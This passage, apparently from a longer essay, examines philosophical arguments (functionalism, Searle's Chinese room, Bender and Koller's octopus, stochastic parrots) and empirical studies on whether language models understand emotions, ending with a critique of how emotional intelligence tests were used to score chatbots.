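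Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model exploits the feature. It is strong evidence of a causal effect but weaker evidence for the last condition, because describing itself as a bridge doesn't help the model succeed at any task. A more informative test for guilt would be to weaken the feature and see whether the model gets worse at predicting who will apologise but not at predicting who will run away.

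Many philosophers also require that a concept can be misapplied. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that models meet this condition, since training preserves internal states because they help prediction, and this gives the states a function. If training preserved a state because it tracks guilt, then its response to mere embarrassment is an error.

### Concepts, situations and principles

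Beckmann and Queloz hold that to understand something is to grasp connections, which they sort into three tiers. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which one feature unites a thing's many forms. A feature for relief, for example, would unite a clear biopsy with the first full night's sleep in months. Conceptual understanding also includes connections that are part of the concept itself. Someone who doesn't connect "bachelor" with "unmarried" lacks the concept of a bachelor, just as someone who doesn't connect guilt with wrongdoing probably lacks the concept of guilt.

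The middle tier is understanding of the state of the world. Some of this understanding is fixed during training, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist or that Lady Macbeth becomes tormented by guilt. Other parts have to change as the model reads. If Alfonso is relieved at nine o'clock but hears at noon that his supervisor is staying, the model has to register that he is no longer relieved.

The best evidence Beckmann and Queloz give for this kind of updating comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. One move in Othello can flip discs along several lines at once, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. Yet the model nearly always produced legal moves, even in a quarter of the game tree that the researchers had excluded from its training. Li and colleagues then trained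 probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to recover the contents of all 64 squares, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. When they altered the model's internal record of the board, it made moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is better evidence than the bridge example that a model uses what it represents internally, because the record explains the model's correct moves as well as its strange ones.

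A remark at a dinner party can change how everyone at the table feels, much as one move in Othello can flip discs across the board. But an Othello square has only three possible states, and nobody has a complete list of what a model would need to track at a dinner party. Beckmann and Queloz warn against overgeneralising from the Othello result. They also report that the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, possibly because simpler methods were then good enough.

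The top level is principled understanding, in which a model finds a rule that unifies many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny model on sums in which numbers wrap round at 113, as hours do at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. The researchers found a mechanism inside the model that turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles. The model moved beyond memorisation only when they penalised large weights, which pushed it towards simple solutions.

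Appraisal theory is the nearest thing to such a rule for emotions. A model with a mechanism for working from appraisals could infer a character's emotion without having seen a similar story. However, the wrapped sums follow one exact rule for all 12,769 pairs of numbers, whereas appraisals are only an imperfect guide to what people feel. A model that reduced emotions to a few principles would predict people worse than one that also kept track of exceptions, so training is less likely to produce a model that relies on a few principles alone. Failing to find a neat rule of this kind inside a model would therefore be only weak evidence that it doesn't understand emotions.

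### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from verbatim recall to general principles, so they don't conclude that it always understands in these ways. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at roughly 92 while others work out the last digit, and together they give 95. In logic puzzles, researchers found a mechanism that handled the form of an argument correctly, but others that responded to its content sometimes outweighed it. Models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd.

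The same thing could happen with guilt. Suppose a stranger steps on a man's foot and the man says "sorry". A mechanism that links apologies to guilt would push the model towards answering that the man feels guilty, while a good concept of guilt would push it towards answering that he doesn't. A wrong answer wouldn't prove that the model lacked the concept, just as a right answer to an easier story wouldn't prove that it had used it.

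The mixture is also a problem for Lewis's method. He says that if two different trios fitted the detective's story, we would be inclined to say that X, Y and Z named nobody. Similarly, if several mechanisms in a model each fill part of the role of a concept of guilt, perhaps none of them is *the* concept. A functionalist could answer that the whole collection fills the role, but then a collection of thousands of rules of thumb would also qualify if it filled the role well enough.

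When Merullo and colleagues removed weights that mattered only for particular inputs, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and recall facts but kept most of its logical reasoning. This suggests that the parts of the model used for recall and reasoning are at least partly separable. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz see the main difference between people and models as people's ability to notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a simpler and more general explanation.

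### Beliefs and desires in a text file

Guilt, as defined above, involves a belief and a wish. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether language agents can have states like these. The agent that planned the Valentine's Day party was a program built around a language model, with a file in which it recorded in English what it had observed and what it wanted. The program passed the relevant sentences to the model, which used them to plan the day. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in the file. The verdict depends on the theory:

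| Theory | What a belief or desire requires | Can such an agent have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and to enter other mental states | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | These, and dispositions to have conscious experiences | Borderline at best, if it isn't conscious |
| Representationalism | An internal representation with the right content and causal powers | Yes |
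| Lewis's functionalism | States that fit the commonplaces | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that fit a scientific theory of human cognition | Perhaps not |

On the representationalist reading, they write, the agents' "language of thought is English". It would also be unusually easy to test whether one of these beliefs has any effect, by deleting the sentence that expresses it and watching what the agent does.

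These agents satisfy Lewis's theory partly because their programmers designed them around the commonplaces, with one entry for what the agent has seen and another for what it wants. The result doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary chatbot without such a file, and researchers would have to look for its beliefs in its internal activity. An agent can also have beliefs and desires without understanding anyone else's. The last two rows matter more for this dispute because both are functionalist and can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that functionalism gives no answer until someone specifies the role.

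### How finely to describe the role

Block turned this into the main objection to functionalism. He called a theory *liberal* if it attributes minds to things that don't have them, and *chauvinist* if it denies minds to things that do. He argued that every version of functionalism is one or the other.

Block's most extreme case of liberalism is the economy of Bolivia. A rich enough sheik could manipulate the country's finances until their inputs, states and outputs had the same causal pattern as his own mind, with his mental states matched to quantities as odd as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. A theory that requires only this pattern would have to attribute mental states to the economy. Block thinks that if anything in this debate is certain, it is that the economy of Bolivia has none.

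Functionalists can avoid such cases by basing the role on detailed human psychology, but this would exclude Block's Martians. They might read our novels and enjoy our films but have minds that rely, for example, on memory where ours rely on computation.

Defining a mental state by particular inputs and outputs raises the same problem. If guilt requires lowered eyes, a language model can't have it, but neither can a snake-like alien. Block also describes someone so badly burned that they can communicate only by controlling their brain waves to send Morse code. That person could still feel guilty, and could certainly understand guilt in others, so the fact that a model communicates only in text doesn't show whether it can feel or understand guilt.

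Enthusiasts and sceptics can both claim that functionalism supports them, because each can choose how much detail to include when describing a concept. An enthusiast can describe the concept of guilt so coarsely that any chatbot has it, and a sceptic can describe it in so much detail that only human beings do.

Lewis has a partial answer. His definitions require only that *most* of the commonplaces hold, and a set of states that comes close enough can still count. Different states can also fill the same role in different species or people. The theory can therefore accommodate a few false commonplaces and Martians with unusual brains, but "close enough" leaves the original question open.

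A bolder response accepts the coarse description. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that cognition depends only on how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever its internal wiring, so even Blockhead has a mind. He counts Lewis as a functionalist of this input-output type, and describes the mainstream view as requiring the right wiring. Pelczar's position is consistent, but it gives up most of what distinguished functionalism from behaviourism in this dispute. It also doesn't show that current language models understand anything, since they don't have the inputs and outputs of a human brain. Pelczar thinks we should take seriously the possibility that they are cognitive agents, but that we can't yet judge whether they are.

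*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* proposes separating what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a *human* belief, to keep the finer description without chauvinism. Martians would then have their own psychological states, related to one another in their own way. A model might likewise have a concept related to our concept of guilt but different in detail. Block considered a similar idea, a universal psychology with families of belief-like and desire-like states. He thought it would solve the problem if it were possible, but he saw no way to tell whether it was. Putnam had been more hopeful that psychologists would find laws that hold across species.

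We can choose a sensible level of detail for one question without a universal psychology, and Mortillaro and Schlegel's definition of emotion understanding already implies such a level. A concept of guilt that met the definition would support inferences about what caused the guilt and what the person will do, and it would respond to changes in what a character believes. The program with three switches fails this test, which doesn't require eyes, hormones or a human memory. A critic can still object that the definition leaves out something essential, but then has to say what is missing and why the therapist needs it.

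The sheik in the Bolivian economy example succeeds because he can match his mental states with any quantities he likes, and researchers who look inside a model with a sufficiently complicated probe have much the same freedom. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this worry about the Othello model, because the first successful probes were complicated. Nanda and colleagues later showed that much simpler probes worked if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and that changing what these probes had found changed the model's moves. Similar evidence that a model has a concept of guilt would be hard to fake. Researchers would need to find the concept with a simple probe, then show that removing it spoils the model's predictions about guilty people but not its other predictions.

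## The deflationary view that matching text is not understanding

Some deflationists would deny that a model understood guilt even if researchers found evidence of a concept of guilt inside it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a computer could answer questions as well as a native speaker and still understand nothing, whatever program it ran. Other deflationists doubt that researchers would find such a concept. They expect models to rely on surface regularities in text and to fail when those regularities stop helping.

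### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out angrily without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most readers will say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's program could give such answers because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that such a program literally understands the stories. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

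He tested the claim by imagining himself doing the program's work:

1. Searle knows no Chinese. Some people lock him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. They hand him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules pick out symbols by shape alone.
3. They hand him a third batch, with more rules, which tell him what symbols to pass back out.
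4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he passes out answers, and the English rules a program.
5. With practice and better rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, although he has done everything the computer does. So running the program isn't enough for understanding, and the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

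If the same people give him stories in English, he answers questions about them equally well and knows what they are about. Nobody reading his answers could tell that he understands one set of stories and not the other. Critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, since he understood French less well than English and German less well still, but he put the computer's understanding at zero.

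Searle later condensed the reasoning into three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out. The first is that programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols by their shape. The second is that human minds have contents, meaning their thoughts are about something. The third is that form alone is not enough for content. If all three are true, no program is enough for a mind.

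The Chinese room supports the third premise, and it challenges functionalism as much as behaviourism. The rule book could include a page on which Searle keeps a running score of each character's relief, raising it when something unwanted ends. He could update that page for years without knowing that it had anything to do with relief.

### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if he doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Paul and Patricia Churchland didn't think this particular room understood anything, but they still objected to reasoning from the part to the whole. They pointed out that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

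Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Some defenders suggested that his head would contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle answered that the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". In his view, the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the dispute was about whether passing that test is enough.

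This answer is weaker than it looks. The philosopher David Cole points out that if Searle memorised the rules and someone asked him in Chinese how tall he is and what he had for breakfast, the replies would not be Searle's answers, since his height, memories and opinions play no part in producing them. Cole and Block both compare the case to multiple personality, with two distinct persons in one head. If that is right, Searle's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese shows only that *he* has none. The idea also fits language models, whose assistant resembles a character that the network writes. On this version of the reply, the character, not the network, would understand Alfonso's relief.

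None of this shows that anything in the room does understand. It shows that Searle can't rule it out by consulting his own experience, so he has to rely on the premise that form is not enough for content. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied that premise with a recipe. A recipe is just symbols, symbols aren't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. A running program, likewise, is a physical process with effects, and not merely a list of symbols. Searle's own comparison is with the weather. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he thought that simulated love, pain and cognition were all in the same position. Much depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, where it is hard to say what a simulated sum lacks. (Searle held that even an adding machine has no idea that its "4" means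 4.)

If someone passes Alfonso's story into the room in Chinese, Searle will hand back the symbol for relief. He has presumably felt relief many times, but he doesn't understand the symbol because nothing connects it to the feeling. The thought experiment therefore doesn't directly support the objection that models can't understand emotions because they have never felt any. A machine that had feelings could also lack the connection between those feelings and the words for them.

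Searle didn't think a camera would supply the link, because its signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols to manipulate. He did think machines could understand, since brains are machines. But he thought an artificial machine would need the brain's power to produce mental states, and he left it to science to find out what that power is.

### The octopus on the cable

While Searle asked what any program could understand, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, asked what a system could learn from text alone. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. This is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention someone could use it to convey. They define understanding as working out *i* from *e*. The intentions concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker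 wants open, so a system that has seen only expressions has too little to learn the relation from, however many it sees.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

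Bender and Koller think that O could make small talk about daily life without A noticing the deception. A then invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build one. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in response to similar messages. A may well accept this, but only because she finds a meaning in it herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat her first.

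When Bender and Koller typed a plea like A's into GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice about bears, so anyone who took the story as a forecast about chatbots has to explain what changed. Bender and Koller could point to the training. They define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict text, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with something else, such as photographs. Many assistants now learn from images as well as text, and all of them learn from human ratings, which carry some information about whether a reply gave people what they wanted. The argument therefore strictly covers only a model that has finished pretraining on text and nothing else, and doesn't settle what an assistant can understand.

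The argument is also weaker for some words than for others. O has only read about coconuts. But if A calls B's latest plan idiotic, B sends nothing for two days, and A then apologises, O has witnessed a quarrel, because the insult, the silence and the apology all took place on the cable. Words such as "offended" and "forgive" partly refer to social events that people carry out in language, and text contains those events as well as descriptions of them. A model trained on forum threads has been in much the same position as O during the quarrel.

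Emotion words also refer to feelings, which the cable doesn't carry. When A sees a ship on the horizon and types that she is weak with relief, O receives only her message. So does B, but he also has his own memories of relief and knows what a ship is. A deflationist can say that this is why B understands her and O doesn't. The appeal to memories belongs to the larger argument over whether understanding an emotion requires having felt it. The appeal to knowledge of ships raises the difficulty with Lewis's definitions again, since O would know that relief follows the sighting of a ship without knowing what ships are.

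Bender and Koller also cite evidence that children learn words largely while they and an adult attend to the same thing. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. A toddler, by contrast, learns "cross" from a parent who says it while the toddler is throwing a shoe. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what a system could learn from text containing far more words than any child hears.

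### Stochastic parrots

The best-known deflationary phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probability. As Lin points out, the claim that models stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning was only one part of a broader critique. Most of the paper concerns other dangers of large models, and its recommendations include weighing environmental impact and financial cost first and documenting training data carefully.

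Grzankowski and colleagues quote Bender and colleagues, who deny that a model's text is grounded in an intention to communicate or in "any model of the reader's state of mind". Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Like A on her island, readers find meaning in the text because they are used to finding a person behind sentences.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boss has finally quit, and she feels understood when it replies that this must be a huge relief. Bender and colleagues are surely right that her feeling is poor evidence that the chatbot understands her, since Weizenbaum's secretary presumably felt something similar when she used ELIZA, his simple pattern-matching program. But they also deny that a model represents its reader's state of mind, which is a claim about what happens inside the model and could turn out to be false.

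The reason they give for it is also weak. Training text is full of people sharing their thoughts with each other, and a model could learn a great deal from it about what people want from one another, even though the text isn't addressed to the model. Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that models learn to represent people's intentions during pretraining, and more so during post-training, when the reward depends on an estimate of what people prefer. Their argument is a reason to look for such representations, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

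### Arguing from failures

Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two general strategies for debunking claims that models have mental states or capacities. They call the one that starts from a model's failures the *robustness strategy*, and illustrate it with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests by other instructors. The tutor starts to suspect cheating, or memorised answers. For a model, the inference goes as follows:

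1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Suppose a model correctly answers that Alfonso feels "relief" when a supervisor leaves. If it gives the same answer after the story is changed so that the supervisor had been protecting his job, a rule of thumb explains its original success better than a concept of relief does. Critics have made the same argument about theory of mind, citing models that failed after small changes to false-belief stories.

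Grzankowski and colleagues accept the strategy in principle but think people apply it too quickly. Their main reply uses Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, the internal capacity, and *performance*, what someone manages on a given occasion. A tired or distracted person can misread a friend's mood without having lost the ability to read moods. Similarly, extra task demands, limits on computation or interference between mechanisms can hide a model's competence.

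A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks understanding when a competent system would often fail in the same way. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has a concept of relief or only shallow rules. On a clear item, a model with the concept would succeed nine times in ten and a model with only the rules three times in ten. One failure should then cut the tester's confidence that the model has the concept from 50 percent to about 13 percent. If awkward wording lowers the first success rate to six in ten and leaves the second unchanged, a failure should cut confidence only to about 36 percent. But a success on the awkward item should also raise confidence less, to about 67 percent instead of 75 percent. Someone who attributes every failure to the difficulty of the test should therefore also give less weight to the successes.

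People fail in systematic ways too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, although Noah built the Ark. Nobody takes this mistake as evidence that they can't read. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to a mistake language models make on an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his son goes into surgery, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models reliably gave this answer, but some still gave it when the user changed the riddle so that the mother died in the crash. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer too quickly.

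The comparison is fair but limited, because Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less likely than models to be fooled by the altered riddle. It also matters whether a model corrects its mistake when told to reread the question, as people generally do with the Moses question.

Developers seldom publish their training data, so testers have to write new test items, but nobody has said how new an item must be. Changing Sally's name is obviously not enough. It is also unclear which departures from human behaviour count as failures. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but if a theorist defines belief to include this discomfort, anything that doesn't feel it has no beliefs by definition. The problem is worse for emotion tests, because people often disagree about what a character feels, as they did about the stories by Gandhi and colleagues. If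 testers marked a model down for every answer that differed from the majority's, they would have to mark down many people too.

### Arguing from origins

The *etiological strategy* starts from what caused the behaviour. A deflationist who uses it can grant that the model's answers are excellent and argue that, given where they came from, they are no evidence of a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues divide these arguments according to whether they make a mental state unnecessary or rule it out, and whether they appeal to the model's training or to its mechanism:

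| | The mental state is unnecessary | The mental state is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A model describes experiences because its training text contains such descriptions | Only a history of modelling other speakers gives understanding of language, and models lack that history |
| **Mechanism** | A model's apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next word, so we needn't suppose that it has beliefs | A model multiplies matrices, which is a disembodied process, and only embodied systems can feel pain |

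According to the arguments in the left-hand column, a behaviour that would normally be evidence of some mental state is not evidence here, because a known cause fully explains it without that state. Grzankowski and colleagues treat Searle's room as the classic example of this in computing. According to the arguments in the right-hand column, the behaviour is evidence only in systems that meet some condition, and models don't meet it.

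To show that a mental state is unnecessary, the deflationist has to show that an explanation without it competes with the explanation that includes it, and is better. Showing that they compete is harder than it seems. We can explain a woman's tears by the activity of her nerve cells and also by her grief, and few people think the first explanation rules out the second. Anyone who thinks that explaining a model's output by matrix multiplication rules out understanding has to say why models are different.

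Explanations that appeal to training have a similar gap. Predicting the next word covers many tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" amounts to solving a logic problem, and completing a new story that ends "and when she heard that the biopsy was clear, she felt" amounts to solving a problem about emotions. The training objective doesn't determine whether the model solves the emotional problem with a shallow rule or a concept of relief.

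A deflationist can reply that the shallow rule is the simpler hypothesis. Beckmann and Queloz describe a version of this position in which a model is in effect a vast tally of which words follow which, such as how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a". They reject it because of what researchers have found inside models.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next word" would explain a right answer about Alfonso, a wrong answer or a poem about his supervisor, so it gives no reason to expect any one of them. "It understands relief" predicts success on related stories, and that prediction could be wrong. The hypothesis that the model learned shallow pattern matching also makes a prediction, that small changes to a story will make the model fail. But this prediction doesn't follow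 from how the model was trained, because the same training could have produced something other than shallow pattern matching.

Anyone who argues that models lack a mental state has more to prove, because they have to show both that a certain condition is necessary for that state and that models don't meet it. Cognitive scientists still disagree, for example, about whether mental states require a body.

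Grzankowski and colleagues concede that when a model reports an experience of its own, descriptions of experience in the training text plausibly explain the report completely, as a rival to the hypothesis that the model is conscious. "I'm so relieved" is therefore very weak evidence that a model feels relief. But when a model correctly answers "Alfonso is relieved" about a new story, it can't simply have borrowed the answer from someone who was describing Alfonso, so its success still needs an explanation.

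### A modest conclusion, and what a deflationist can keep

Neither strategy rules out mental states in general, so Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call *modest inflationism*. They think we may cautiously attribute mental states to models when we can understand those states in undemanding terms, as we can with knowledge, beliefs and desires. They urge greater caution about consciousness, moral agency and imaginative creativity, which are more demanding.

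Grzankowski and colleagues' example of an undemanding account of belief is Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism, which requires only an internal state with the right content and causal role. Human beliefs may require more, perhaps self-awareness or emotion, so they call the simpler state an "F-belief" and argue that it is still a genuine kind of mental state. If a model meets Fodor's conditions, it really has F-beliefs. Their working hypothesis is that models sometimes do.

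They also give some weight to how many people talk about models in mental terms. Ordinary usage helps determine what a word refers to, as it does with "plant", even if scientists later find that some things people call plants, such as kelp, aren't. This is the weakest part of the case because, as Lin observes, interfaces and post-training encourage models to give first-person, reassuring replies, so companies have partly created the impression behind the public's usage.

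Neither of their lists includes understanding emotions. It seems undemanding on Mortillaro and Schlegel's definition, which requires only reasoning about an emotion, but it is as demanding as consciousness if it requires having felt the emotion.

A deflationist can accept most of these replies and still have a defensible position. They could, for example, drop the general argument and claim that current models fail too often and too strangely to have particular concepts, such as relief. Each such claim has to be judged on the evidence for that capacity.

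A deflationist can also question the assumption that we should take an apparent mind at face value until we find a reason not to. Searle accepted this for a robot that behaved like a person, but thought that learning it ran on a program would be such a reason. A deflationist can add that a pen-pal's letters are good evidence of a mind partly because we know of no other way to produce them. For language models we do know another way, which is to train them on an enormous amount of other people's writing. Fluent and sympathetic prose is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a stranger, though this doesn't show that models lack understanding.

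A follower of Searle can also reject F-beliefs. Fodor's account requires an internal state to have content, and Searle denied that anything in a computer has content beyond what its makers and users attribute to it. The dispute is then about what gives a state its content, which no test of a model's answers can settle. This protects the deflationist's position from such tests, but it also has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that if a system used language as well as people do in every context, the "real" understanding it supposedly lacked would be undetectable and make no difference to anything.

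### Five questions on which the views part

Behaviourism and functionalism are views about what understanding is, and their supporters could still conclude that current models don't have it. The table below shows what supporters of each view would expect if models do understand emotions and mental states. The last column shows what a deflationist who thinks models rely on shallow patterns would expect. Searle could accept any result in the first four rows without changing his mind. The fifth row partly concerns what the word "understanding" requires, so its entries are verdicts more than predictions.

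| Question | Behaviourist | Functionalist | Deflationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do high scores on emotional intelligence tests go beyond textbook knowledge? | Models do as well on new, varied and open-ended cases | Models do well because they track what characters want, expect and blame | Scores fall as the cases move away from published material |
| How do models solve false-belief tests? | In a way that also works on stories nobody has published | By representing what each character believes, so that altering this representation changes the answer | By matching familiar stories, so that small changes cause errors |
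| Does a model's knowledge about people guide its actions? | Its advice and choices fit what it states | The same internal states produce both its statements and its choices | It often states a fact and then acts as if the fact were false |
| What do the internal states do? | It doesn't matter, provided that the behaviour is right | They represent emotions across many situations and help to cause the right predictions | They mostly track words and topics |
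| Does understanding an emotion require feeling? | No | No, if something that feels nothing can fill the role of the concept | Yes, according to some |

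## Whether emotional intelligence tests measure more than textbook knowledge

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five emotional intelligence tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the tests' original validation studies. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average, at 76 percent.

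| Test | What the test-taker does | Source of the right answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Picks the emotion a situation causes, or the cause of an emotion | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Picks two emotions that fit a person's thoughts, body and behaviour | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
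| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Picks the most effective action for someone who is upset | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Regulation) | Picks two thoughts to have when upset at work | A list of healthy and unhealthy strategies | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (Management) | Picks a response to someone else's emotion at work | Conflict-management theory | 75% | 45% |

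In their paper, Schlegel and colleagues conclude only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions. In the University of Geneva press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do*, Mortillaro went further and said that the models understand emotions. Whether the scores support this stronger claim depends on what it takes to answer the test questions correctly.

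### Where the right answers come from

In one item of the regulation test, you finish a major project and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You have to pick two of four thoughts: that you should have been better organised, that bosses are never fully satisfied, that the client was very pleased, or that your boss is always unfair to you. The second and third earn marks because the test scores acceptance and positive refocusing as healthy strategies. Blaming yourself or your boss earns nothing. All 28 items follow this pattern, so someone who had memorised the test's nine strategies could get full marks without thinking about the people or situations described.

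People averaged 56 percent on this test, only slightly above the 50 percent expected from random picks, since one healthy and one unhealthy thought earn half a mark. Their score partly reflects habit, because the test asks what they *would* think, and an honest worrier will choose a worrier's thoughts even if she knows they do her no good. The models' 86 percent reflects knowledge. The management test also asks people what they would do. Without these two tests, the models' average lead falls from 25 points to about 21, so this wording explains only a small part of the lead.

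The answer key for the management test comes from a theory about when to accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid, and each approach is the right answer to exactly four of the 20 items. A test-taker who knows the theory still has to decide which approach suits a colleague who has just lost his job and starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. Having to make that decision may be why the models did worst on this test.

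Appraisal theory and common sense can give different answers. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an item in which Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion. Many people would say that he feels pride. The correct answer is joy, presumably because the wording makes the promotion something that happens to Kevin rather than something he achieved. A model that has learned the theory has an advantage here over an undergraduate who hasn't, even if the undergraduate could predict a real Kevin's behavior just as well. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated some of a model's "wrong" answers on this test, and some turned out to be reasonable readings of the situation.

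So a model can lose marks for agreeing with ordinary people instead of theorists. The scores still have some value, because on every test except the regulation test, a model has to apply the theory to a particular case, not just state it.

### Whether the models had seen the items

The items of the two Situational Tests and the Blends test are on the public web, but the regulation items are under copyright, and Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of them. If the models were mainly recalling answers, they should have scored almost perfectly on the published tests and worse on the regulation test. Instead they scored highest on the regulation test, and they missed about nine of the 42 items on emotion understanding, although those answers are online in bold type. Wholesale recall can't explain these results. Some exposure to the items may still have raised the scores, and the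 regulation test is the easiest to pass by other means.

Items that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways. But some of the shared mistakes may come from questionable answer keys, since people and models would both lose points for the same sensible answer.

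The human averages are also a modest standard. They come from 112 and 200 Australian undergraduates on the two Situational Tests, 180 online workers on the Blends test, and 149 students and university staff on the other two. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the same tests, two of them in short form, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62 percent. The models would lead this group by about 19 points, which is still a large lead over the average person, but these averages don't show how the models compare with people who are good at such tasks.

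The statistics make the models' lead over people look more certain than it is. For each test, Schlegel and colleagues compared people with 60 sets of model answers, but these came from running only six models ten times each, and runs of the same model are much more alike than different people are.

### ChatGPT-4 as a test writer

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test. They first told it the right answers to the items it had missed, then asked it for new situations, new answer options and an answer key. A model that only recited would have produced copies, so 434 people compared the 105 new situations with the originals. They found a close match for 13. Some of these matches were loose. For example, one paired an actor's stage fright with an employee's fear of leading a meeting.

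Each of the 467 adults then took one original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it. They averaged 62 percent on the originals and 63 percent on the new versions, which Schlegel and colleagues found statistically equivalent. But scores on some individual tests differed widely, in opposite directions. People scored 93 percent on the new emotion management test and 69 percent on the original, but only 47 percent on the new Blends test and 68 percent on the original.

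A person's score on one of the new versions, which ChatGPT-4 wrote, is how often they chose the answer ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. On emotion understanding, people chose ChatGPT-4's answer 62 percent of the time and the psychologists' answer 63 percent of the time, so they found its judgements about situations it had invented about as acceptable as the official ones. This is better evidence that it understands emotions than a score on published items. People agreed with ChatGPT-4 47 percent of the time on the Blends test, which is harder to interpret because the items could have been hard or ChatGPT-4 could have been wrong.

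The new tests were also weaker measures in some ways. If a test measures one ability, people who get one item right should be more likely to get the others right. Psychologists often measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when scores on the items are strongly correlated. It was 0.11 for ChatGPT-4's test of emotion understanding and 0.41 for the short version of the original. However, people who did well on either version also tended to do well on the Blends test, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.45, so both versions measure something relevant. Part of what they measure is vocabulary, which correlated at 0.37 with scores on the original. Language models have very large vocabularies, which gives them an advantage on these tests that has little to do with understanding people.

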